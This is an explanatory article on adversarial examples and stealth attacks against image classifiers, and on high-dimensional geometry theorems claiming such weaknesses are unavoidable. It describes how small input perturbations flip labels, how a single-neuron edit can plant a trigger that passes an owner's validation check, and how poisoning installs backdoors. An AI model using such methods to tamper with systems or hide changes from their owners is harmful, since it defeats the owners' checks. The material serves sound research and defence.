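# Attacks that leave a classifier's accuracy intact: adversarial examples, stealth attacks and the case that they are unavoidable

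## How a classifier can be accurate and still be subverted

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Classifiers read number plates, match faces to passports, screen medical scans and filter spam. Their developers judge them mainly by accuracy, the share of new examples they label correctly. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, have found that a classifier can be very accurate and still give an attacker the label they want on inputs they choose.

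An attacker can change either the input or the classifier. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make an unaltered classifier change its answer. A *stealth attack* is a small change to the classifier itself that leaves its answers on the owner's tests the same but alters its answer on an input the attacker has prepared. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) introduced the term in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Some mathematicians argue from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions that one or both of these weaknesses are unavoidable.

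### Labels, boundaries and distances

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to every point in that space.

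A neural network computes this function in layers, each of which turns one vector into another using weights set during training. The last layer gives a score for every class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The vectors inside the network, before the last layer, belong to its *feature space*, also called latent space. Some of the arguments about dimension concern the input space and others concern feature space, which usually has a different number of coordinates.

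The *decision boundary* is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. Typical data points lie some distance from it, called the *margin*. An adversarial example is an input close to a data point but on the other side of the boundary. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) therefore measure a point's susceptibility by its distance from the boundary.

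How short the step is depends on the ruler. Write the perturbation as δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), one change for each coordinate. Two measures of its size recur in the literature:

- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|, which limits how far any single coordinate may move.

The same change can have very different sizes in the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A common limit in experiments is 8/255 in the maximum norm, or about 0.031. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture change by that much, the Euclidean length of the change is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74.

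We can define two kinds of accuracy once we have a way to measure the size of a perturbation. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore attack the classifier and measure the share of inputs that it still labels correctly under every attack they try. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. One 2024 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the model's design.

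A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. In April 2026, RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues founded, listed an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. For every picture that the network labelled correctly, the attacks found a change within the limit that made it wrong. The top entry, which used *adversarial training* (training on perturbed images with their correct labels), reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Most hardened models do worse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy across 98 of them. Their clean accuracy was about 7.6 points lower than that of comparable networks without the hardening.

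*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63%, higher than the leaderboard's top figure, for a classifier that makes random choices as it runs. Croce and colleagues exclude such classifiers from the leaderboard because randomness weakens the standard attacks without necessarily making the model safer, so the two figures should not be ranked together.

### The discovery and the linear explanation

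Adversarial examples are older than today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces them to work in 2004 on linear spam filters. It credits two groups, working independently in 2013, with an effective general method for finding adversarial examples. One of these groups coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013).

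Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Two of the networks mislabelled only 1.54% and 1.64% of the test digits. The researchers then searched for the smallest change to each digit that would produce a wrong label. These changes reduced accuracy to 0%, with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise was far less effective. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, left 51% of them correctly labelled.

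The examples also carried over from one network to another. Those made for the first of the two networks fooled the second 20.3% of the time, while random noise of larger average size caused it no errors. Szegedy and colleagues found some carry-over even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the errors are hard to attribute to chance features of one training run.

Early explanations pointed to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the reverse, that the networks are too linear, and their argument needs only the simplest classifier there is. Give each coordinate xᵢ of the input a weight wᵢ, and compute the score

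s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where b is a constant. The classifier answers A if the score is zero or more and B if it is negative. Now let an attacker change each coordinate by at most e. To lower the score as far as possible he subtracts e wherever the weight is positive and adds e wherever it is negative. Every coordinate then pushes the same way, and the total shift is

e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = n × e × (average size of a weight).

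The maximum norm of the change is still e, however large n is, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

Suppose, for example, that n = 3,072, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and e = 8/255. Changing one coordinate by e moves the score by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them together moves it by 0.96. If the attacker had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would have cancelled, and the typical shift would have been about 0.017.

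Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on the score before the attack. The distance from a point to the boundary of a linear classifier is |s| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in the maximum norm and |s| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) in the Euclidean norm. A picture with a score of 0.5 would lie 0.016 from the boundary in the maximum norm, about four of the 255 steps in a colour value. A picture with a score of 5 would keep its label under any change of up to 8/255 per coordinate. High dimension alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a small change can flip the label. If the scores of ordinary inputs grew with n as fast as the sum of the absolute weights, the extra coordinates would give the attacker no advantage. The linear example explains how imperceptible changes can add up to a large shift in the score, but showing that the shift must be large enough to change the label requires further assumptions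 about the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with its score converted to a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.25. That would be a large change to a photograph, but these digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

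The same reasoning applies to deep networks because a smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes, takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to alter a photograph so that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, changed its answer. They changed each pixel by about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, a network deeper than the logistic regression misclassified 89.4% of the images they perturbed in this way. Their main evidence that near-linearity is the cause is the success of such a crude method, a single step along a straight line.

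### Who alters what

In an adversarial example attack, the attacker controls only the model's input and leaves the model exactly as its owner trained and tested it. In the white-box setting, he has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. Vassilev and colleagues also describe black-box attacks, in which he can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and which often succeed with fewer than a thousand queries. Attackers outside the laboratory do not always use such mathematical methods. In one study cited in their taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

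To carry out a stealth attack, someone must be able to edit the system itself. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as a contest between this Attacker and an Owner, who runs the system. The Attacker might be a disgruntled member of the development team. It could also be a supplier, because many organisations download trained models from public repositories, adapt a model that someone else built, or pay a cloud company to do the training.

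The Owner knows that tampering is possible. To detect it, the Owner keeps a secret *validation set*, a finite list of inputs with the untouched model's outputs, and from time to time checks that the model still reproduces those outputs. (In machine learning, the term usually means data for tuning a model.) The Attacker knows an upper limit on the list's length but not its contents. He wants the model to pass the check and also to give his chosen output on a *trigger*, an input that he knows and the Owner does not.

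In symbols, let F be the original model, Fₐ the altered one, V the validation set and u′ the trigger. The attack succeeds if

|F(u) − Fₐ(u)| ≤ ε for every u in V, and |F(u′) − Fₐ(u′)| ≥ Δ,

where ε is zero or very small and Δ is large enough to change the label. The definition makes no mention of correct labels. The Owner is comparing the model with its own past behaviour, and if ε is zero the comparison shows no difference whatever, so clean accuracy on those inputs cannot change either. Tyukin and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an attacker can achieve this with high probability by changing a single artificial neuron.

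Stealth attacks are easy to confuse with *data poisoning*, in which the attacker adds or modifies training examples so that the owner's own training builds the weakness into the model. Poisoning is often used to install a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with its key change the model's output on inputs they choose. The key may be a small visual pattern that can be added to any picture. Tyukin and colleagues distinguish stealth attacks from poisoning in two ways. A poisoner accepts some change in the model's performance, provided it stays within what the owner expects, whereas a stealth attack can leave the outputs on the validation set unchanged. Poisoning also works through training, while a stealth attack edits a finished model and requires no retraining.

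Terms differ somewhat outside this line of work. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks by adversarial example "evasion" and attacks in which someone controls the model's parameters "model poisoning". A stealth attack would count as model poisoning, even though it involves no poisoned data.

### Two facts about high-dimensional space

Intuition from two or three dimensions fails badly in three thousand, and the theorems about both kinds of attack exploit the failure.

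Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, so an inner ball with 99% of the radius holds a fraction 0.99ⁿ of the volume. That is 97% in three dimensions, 37% in 100, about 0.004% in 1,000, and about four parts in a hundred trillion in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. If the points of some class fill a ball evenly and the decision boundary runs along the surface, nearly all of them are a short step from another class. Tyukin and colleagues based their 2020 existence theorem for adversarial examples on this calculation. The conclusion can fail if the data are concentrated near the centre of the ball, so the theorem has to assume a limit on how densely the data can cluster.

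The other fact is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a short derivation in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. A random vector x of length 1 satisfies x₁² + … + xₙ² = 1. Every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n, and the typical size of x₁ is about 1/√n. x₁ is also the cosine of the angle between x and the first coordinate axis, and any fixed direction could serve as that axis. In three dimensions the typical cosine is 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of 55 degrees. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.018, and the angle is 89 degrees. Large exceptions are rare. Even Markov's inequality, a crude bound, limits the chance of a cosine above 0.14 in 3,072 dimensions to less than 2%.

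This is why an attack shifts the score so much more than random noise of the same Euclidean length. A linear classifier responds only to the part of a perturbation that lies along its weights. An attacker puts the whole perturbation there, while random noise has only roughly 1/√n of its length in that direction. In the worked example, the attack shifted the score by 0.96 and the coin tosses by 0.017, a ratio of about 55, which is √n for n = 3,072. Near-perpendicularity also helps a stealth attacker, because a neuron tuned to the trigger's direction will hardly respond to inputs in unrelated directions.

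Such results are examples of *concentration of measure*, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all the probability lies close to any set that holds at least half of it.

### What "unavoidable" can mean

People who call these attacks unavoidable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

People who call these attacks unavoidable may mean that the weakness must exist. Bastounis and colleagues use "inevitability" in this sense, to mean that a typical input has, with high probability, a small perturbation that changes its assigned class. They distinguish it from "computability", which is whether anyone can find that perturbation in practice. Any claim of inevitability assumes conditions on the data, the classifier and the size of the perturbation, and it is relevant to a real system only to the extent that those conditions hold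 there.

They may mean that tests cannot reveal the weakness, which is a separate question from whether it exists. The CIFAR-10 network with 0.0% robust accuracy has adversarial examples around every picture it labels correctly, and standard attacks find them easily. A model need not contain a stealth attack, but if someone has planted one, the owner's validation set may never reveal it. Detection also depends on the test, since a search that follows the gradient may easily find a weakness that random noise almost never uncovers.

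Calling these attacks unavoidable may also mean that nobody can remove the weakness, at least without unacceptable sacrifices. An owner who cannot tell whether a supplier has tampered with a model could still remove any tampering by training a replacement on trusted data and machines. Adversarial examples have been harder to eliminate. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack from zero to nearly three quarters, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but the remaining quarter is still open to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that stronger attacks later defeated, including 13 in a single paper. That record is a good reason to distrust the next defence, but it does not prove that every possible defence will fail.

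## The argument that high dimension forces adversarial examples to exist

On the linear explanation, adversarial examples come from the way neural networks compute, so a different kind of classifier might not have them. Some mathematicians go further and argue that every classifier has them, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all the data must lie close to the decision boundary, wherever that boundary runs. Several groups proved theorems of this kind between 2018 and 2020. The theorems apply to almost any classifier, and their assumptions are mostly about the distribution of the data.

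### Sets that grow to fill the space

Take any set of points that holds at least half the probability in some space, and add to it every point within a distance e. The enlarged set is called its e-expansion. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, measure how fast such sets grow with the standard *concentration function*:

α(e) = the largest probability that the e-expansion of any such set can leave out.

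In a space with concentration of measure, α(e) is close to zero even when e is much smaller than the typical distance between two points.

For example, expanding the southern hemisphere of an ordinary globe of radius 1 by 0.1 adds a narrow band north of the equator and raises the share of the surface covered from 50% to 55%. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the same expansion raises the share to more than 99.5%. A random point on that sphere is typically only about 0.03 from the equator, so a band 0.1 wide covers nearly all of the northern hemisphere.

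Of all sets that cover half the surface of a sphere, the hemisphere expands the least. Paul Lévy found this result, which is a spherical version of the classical *isoperimetric inequality*. In the classical version, the ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with a given volume. A set with a ragged or folded outline has more border, and so more close neighbours. The theorems can therefore ignore the design of the classifier, because complications in its decision boundary only bring more points close to the boundary.

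### Images spread through a cube

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, each image is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube, which has volume 1. The images of a class c follow a probability density over the cube, and U is the highest value of that density. A class spread evenly through the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly through a thousandth of it has U = 1,000.

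The classifier may divide the cube among the classes in any way, provided that c gets no more than half the volume. At least one class always meets this condition. Now pick a random image from class c. With probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πe²)/(2πe),

either the classifier already mislabels it or some point within Euclidean distance e of it has a different label.

The proof starts with the region outside label c, which fills at least half the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the e-expansion of this region covers all but a volume of at most exp(−πe²)/(2πe). The uncovered points are the safe ones, which have the label c and lie more than e from any point with a different label. Since the density never exceeds U, a random image of the class is safe with probability at most U times that volume.

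The inequality for the cube comes from one for the normal distribution, where the slowest-growing sets are those on one side of a flat boundary. The function that turns normally distributed values into evenly distributed ones between 0 and 1 shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. A set in the cube therefore needs a shorter step to cover the same share. (The theorem as first printed has exp(−2πe²), a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.)

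For e = 1, the fraction exp(−πe²)/(2πe) is 0.0069. If U = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is either mislabelled or within distance 1 of another label. If U = 1,000, the formula gives 1 − 6.9, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. A distance of 1 is small for a CIFAR-10 picture, since it amounts to a typical change of 0.018 in each of the 3,072 values, or fewer than five of the 255 steps. Two random points in that cube are about 23 apart.

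The result for U = 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the class then fills the whole cube evenly. If the classifier gives the class at most half the volume, it mislabels at least half of the class's images before any attack. The bound is still 98.6% for U = 2, which is a better test because a classifier could then label the class perfectly.

Even when U = 1,000, increasing e from 1 to 1.7 brings the guarantee back to about 99%, because the distance needed grows only like √(ln U/π). But U can itself grow exponentially with dimension. Suppose a class evenly fills a box whose sides are half as long as the cube's. In 3,072 dimensions, U is then 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula gives no information until e reaches about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends mostly on the density limit, and real image classes may be packed much too tightly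 for it to apply.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. Under the maximum norm with the usual limit of 8/255, the formula gives no useful bound even for U = 1. A better proof would not help much, because the theorem is supposed to cover every classifier, including those that are useless for photographs. One such classifier checks only whether a particular pixel value is above or below one half. For images spread evenly through the cube, a change of up to 8/255 per value can alter its answer for only about 6% of them.

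Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound for attacks that change a few values by any amount. With probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n), an image is either already mislabelled or can be given another label by changing at most k of its n values. With U = 2 and n = 3,072, changing 136 values is enough for 99% of the class.

Shafahi and colleagues don't think that dimension alone causes adversarial examples. They imagine a "big MNIST", made by replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b² and the Euclidean length of every image by b. They prove that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier also grows by a factor of b. Relative to their length, the enlarged images are no easier to attack, because U rises fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

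Their experiments fit this account. Ordinarily trained networks became more fragile on the enlarged digits, but after adversarial training the tolerated perturbation doubled each time the width of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures were far easier to attack than those trained on digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, although the two kinds of image have nearly the same number of values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U. They could test only particular networks, though, so the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from a limit on all classifiers or from weaknesses in the networks tested.

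They also describe possible ways around the theorem. A classifier that may answer "don't know" doesn't have to assign every point in the cube to a class, although an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. Adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute. If the images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to the images thickens the surface, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images, but the thickened class may still have a very large U.

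### A class inside a ball

The 2020 theorem of Tyukin and colleagues limits the density only inside a single ball, rather than throughout the space. For some class A, it assumes that:

- a set of points, which we can call the core of the class, lies inside a ball of radius r;
- the classifier gives every point in the core the label A, but within a distance D of every point on the ball's surface there is a point with another label;
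- the core holds at least a share ν of the class's probability, and the density of the class inside the ball is never more than C times what it would be if the class filled the ball evenly.

The density condition is a form of *smeared absolute continuity*, and a distribution that satisfies it is called a smeared distribution. C has the same role here as U in the cube.

Consider a smaller ball with the same centre and radius r − e. Its volume is (1 − e/r)ⁿ times that of the full ball, so it holds at most C(1 − e/r)ⁿ of the class. The rest of the core, at least ν − C(1 − e/r)ⁿ of the class, must lie in the outer shell. From any point in the shell, a step of at most e reaches the surface and a further step of at most D reaches another label. If P(A) is the share of all inputs that belong to class A, a random input therefore has an adversarial example within distance e + D with probability at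 least

P(A)·(ν − C(1 − e/r)ⁿ),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose that the core holds 90% of the class, C is 2, and e is 1% of the radius. In 100 dimensions, the inner ball may hold up to 73% of the class, which leaves at least 17% in the shell. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner ball holds less than 0.01% and the shell holds almost the full 90%. If A is one of ten equally common classes, the shell holds at least 1.7% of all inputs in 100 dimensions and almost 9% in 1,000. Even at 1.7%, there is at least an 82% chance that 100 random inputs include a vulnerable one, which is of some use to an attacker who can wait for a suitable input.

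The result holds even for fairly dense data. With C = 1,000 instead of 2, the guarantee starts at 698 dimensions instead of 80, and in 1,000 dimensions it still covers 86% of the class. As in the cube, the guarantee fails if C grows exponentially with n.

The assumption about D is more doubtful. Suppose two classes fill balls of radius r whose centres are 4r apart, and a classifier has a flat boundary halfway between them. The point of each ball nearest the boundary is r away from it, and the farthest is 3r away. Since the condition must hold for every point on the ball's surface, D has to be at least 3r. The theorem then guarantees adversarial examples within 3r + e, which adds nothing, because every point in the ball is within 3r of the boundary. Higher dimension pushes the data outwards to the ball's surface but doesn't bring that surface closer to another class.

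The theorem is informative when the classifier's boundary fits tightly around the data, so that D is close to zero, but not when the margin is wide. Shafahi and colleagues prove, rather than assume, that another label is nearby, but their proof requires the class to be spread thinly over the whole cube.

Tyukin and colleagues let the n coordinates belong either to the input or to the network's feature space. A short step in feature space is an attack on the system only if some small change to the image produces it, and the theorem does not show that such a change exists.

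### Classifiers that already make mistakes

Mahloujifar and colleagues start from the fact that real classifiers misclassify some ordinary inputs. They show that, in a concentrated space, almost every input is close to a misclassified one, even when such errors are rare.

Suppose the error rate is higher than α(e₁), and suppose also that at least half the inputs lie farther than e₁ from every error. By concentration, expanding the set of those inputs by e₁ would take in all but at most α(e₁) of the probability. The errors hold more than α(e₁), so the expanded set would contain some of them, and at least one input in the original set would be within e₁ of an error, which contradicts the second assumption. More than half of all inputs must therefore lie within e₁ of an error. Expanding this majority by e₂ takes in all but at most α(e₂) of the inputs, all of them within e₁ + e₂ of an error.

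The inequality of Shafahi and colleagues applies to data spread evenly through the unit cube. It implies that if a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs, 99% of inputs lie within a distance of 1.86 of a mistake, however many dimensions the cube has. That distance is close to 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would increase the distance only to 2.82.

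The same reasoning covers spheres and normal distributions. It also covers any distribution with independent coordinates if we measure distance by the number of coordinates changed. In each case the perturbation needed is roughly 1/√n of the typical distance between points. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images form a concentrated space.

They also apply it to training data. A training set of m examples is a point in a space with m coordinates, and changing one coordinate means replacing one example. A learning algorithm that makes no random choices might mislabel a certain image after training on 1% of all possible training sets. With sets of 50,000 examples, an attacker who can see the whole set could raise the chance of that error to 99% by replacing at most 679 examples with other correctly labelled ones. This result, too, shows that the replacements exist but gives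 no efficient way to find them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the link between errors and adversarial examples on artificial data whose geometry they knew exactly. The points lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points.

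The classifier still made mistakes, although 20 million random tests had found none. The researchers searched for them by following the gradient while staying on the sphere, so every point they tried was a legitimate member of its class and belonged to the data distribution. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake they found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

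Gilmer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error. The distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around a pole, but in high dimension a cap that covers even 1% of the sphere extends almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. In n dimensions, the average distance is then about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. They trained three kinds of network with different amounts of data, and all came close to this limit.

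The limit disappears if there are no errors, because the theorem requires some mistakes on the inner sphere, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres result as applying even to an optimal classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, with quadratic units, that classified the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples by their definition. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect method for the same data. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on only a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. Its decision boundary was wrong in more than 300 of the 500 directions.

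On handwritten digits, the geometry seems to force much less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A network they trained had an error rate of only 0.7%, but its errors were 1.3 away on average. The error rate therefore can't explain most of that closeness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry rather than a proof about photographs.

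### Images from a generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, require neither the density limit nor the initial errors. They assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns d independent, normally distributed random numbers into a picture, as some generative neural networks do. The pictures may then lie on a thin surface inside the cube, which would make U infinite. The generator has to be smooth, meaning that moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most L × t.

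If no class has more than half the probability, then for any classifier at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−e²/(2L²))

of the pictures have a differently labelled picture from the same generator within distance e. The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution. In the space of random numbers, most points are a short step from another label, and because the generator is smooth, a short step there produces a small change in the picture.

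At e = 2L the bound is 83%. The list of random numbers has an average length of about √d. If we scale the pictures to the same average length, 2L is a small perturbation as long as L is far below √d. The relevant dimension is therefore d, the number of ways in which the pictures vary, not the number of pixels. The bound also rises with the number of classes. At e = L, a more exact version gives 68% for two equally common classes and 89% for ten.

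Szegedy and colleagues observed that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, and the theorem also offers a reason for this. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of pictures, and no class comes too close to half the probability, then at e = 2L at least 73% of pictures have a perturbation that changes both classifiers' answers.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with real networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. The bound implies that a quarter of the pictures change label under some perturbation no longer than a tenth of the picture's length. Attacks achieved this with perturbations of about 0.0002 of the picture's length on an ordinary network and 0.002 on an adversarially trained one, so the networks were 500 and 50 times as fragile as the theorem requires. Some of the gap may be due to a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness,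 which loosens the bound. Even so, the theorem allows for much more robust classifiers, and it cannot explain why the perturbations that defeat existing networks are so small.

### A changed answer or a wrong one

The theorems do not all define an adversarial example the same way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three definitions, under which an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer, if the answer is wrong for the altered image, or if the answer differs from the true label of the original image. These definitions nearly always agree when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows, but they can differ in the theorems.

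| Theorem | Data | Classifier | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Class density at most U throughout the cube | Any that gives the class at most half the volume | An answer other than the original's true class |
| Tyukin and colleagues | Class density limited within one ball | Any with another label within D of every point on the ball's surface | A changed answer |
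| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Any whose error rate exceeds α(e₁) | A wrong answer for the altered input |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Any with errors on the inner sphere | A wrong answer for the altered input |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | Any (the simple bound needs every class at or below half the probability) | A changed answer |

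Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two definitions with points on a high-dimensional sphere, where each point's true class is the hemisphere it is in. Nearly all the points are close to the equator, so a classifier that is always right changes its answer under tiny perturbations. Each new answer is still right, because the point has crossed into the other hemisphere. This perfect classifier is therefore extremely vulnerable by the first definition but has no adversarial examples by the second.

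*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between theorems that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test errors and theorems that hold for every classifier. The second kind applies to human judgement too, since a person sorting pictures into classes computes a function of the pictures. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence, which means that either small changes can alter what people see in most pictures, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many dimensions.

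The cube theorem leads to the same choice. Suppose people would give every picture of a cat the same label after any change of length 5, which is equivalent to changing each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 23 of its 255 steps. Cat pictures surely occupy less than half the cube, so the theorem applies to people's labels, and those labels can be this stable only if U for cats is at least 4 × 10³⁵. With a U that large, the bound doesn't restrict a neural network at that distance either. A theorem that covers every classifier therefore can't show that machines must fail on small changes that never mislead people. The theorems of Gilmer and Mahloujifar can show this because they assume a classifier that is sometimes wrong, but they need data concentrated enough to put those errors close to everything else.

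## The argument that high accuracy and resistance to noise conceal the weakness

None of these theorems deals with what the owner of a vulnerable classifier would notice. If the owner adds random noise to some test images and the labels hardly ever change, they might conclude that there are few wrong answers near the data. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026), a study of image filters as a defence, argues similarly that adversarial examples must be a small subset of all possible changes, because if they were frequent, a few samples of random noise would turn one up.

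Sutton and colleagues show that a noise test can be misleading. In their models, the classifier is accurate and a small attack can change the label of nearly every input, yet random noise of the same length or longer almost never does. They call this the paradox of apparent stability.

### One point near a flat boundary

Take a single input at distance e from the decision boundary, and suppose the boundary is flat nearby. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a step only slightly longer than e. A tester who doesn't know it adds random noise, drawn evenly from a ball of radius d around the input, where d is larger than e. Sutton and colleagues prove that the noise changes the label with probability at most

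½(1 − e²/d²)^(n/2).

The part of the noise ball beyond the boundary is a cap that fits inside half of a smaller ball. The smaller ball is centred on the nearest point of the boundary and has radius √(d² − e²). The formula follows from the ratio of the two balls' volumes.

Let e = 0.05 and d = 0.1. In three dimensions, 16% of the noise would cross the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the bound on that share is below 10⁻¹⁹², so no tester could draw enough samples to see a changed label.

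The region of wrong answers fills half of the whole space in this example. Noise still misses it because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the attack. Noise of length 0.1 typically moves the input only about 0.0018 towards or away from the boundary, which is 0.05 from the input. Normally distributed noise and noise spread evenly over a cube behave much like noise from a ball, because they also have an almost constant length in high dimensions.

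Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for flat and nearly flat boundaries, random noise must be roughly √n times as long as the shortest attack to have a fair chance of changing the label. In the example, that length is about 2.8. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtained similar results for other kinds of noise and found that these results accurately predicted how deep networks behave.

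Fawzi and his co-authors also consider an attacker who can search only among combinations of m random directions. The shortest attack is then about √(n/m) times e. With 31 directions out of 3,072, it is about ten times e, compared with 55 times for a single random direction. Even this limited search therefore gives an attacker a large advantage over noise.

### Two overlapping balls

The single-point result assumes a given distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues next describe a classification problem in which nearly all points are that close. Each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2e apart. The classifier's boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres. Each class has a smeared distribution, with a density at most A times that of an evenly filled ball.

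With e = 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely. In three dimensions the classifier would be right only 54% of the time. But in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the points in a ball lie very close to the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary. Because that slice is on the correct side of the boundary and only 0.05 from it, the classifier is accurate but its inputs are vulnerable to small changes.

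The table gives the bounds for evenly filled balls (A = 1) with d = 0.1. The last column gives the values calculated directly, which is possible because the shape is simple.

| Property | Formula | Bound | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | at least 1 − ½A(1 − e²)^(n/2) | at least 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Points open to an attack of length d | at least 1 − ½A(1 − (d − e)²)^(n/2) | at least 98.9% | 99.7% |
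| Random perturbations that end in a wrong answer | at most A(1 − (e/(1 + d))²)^(n/2) | at most 4.2% | 0.29% |

The formula for noise also counts points that the classifier got wrong before anyone added noise, so the noise itself raises the error rate only from 0.28% to 0.29%.

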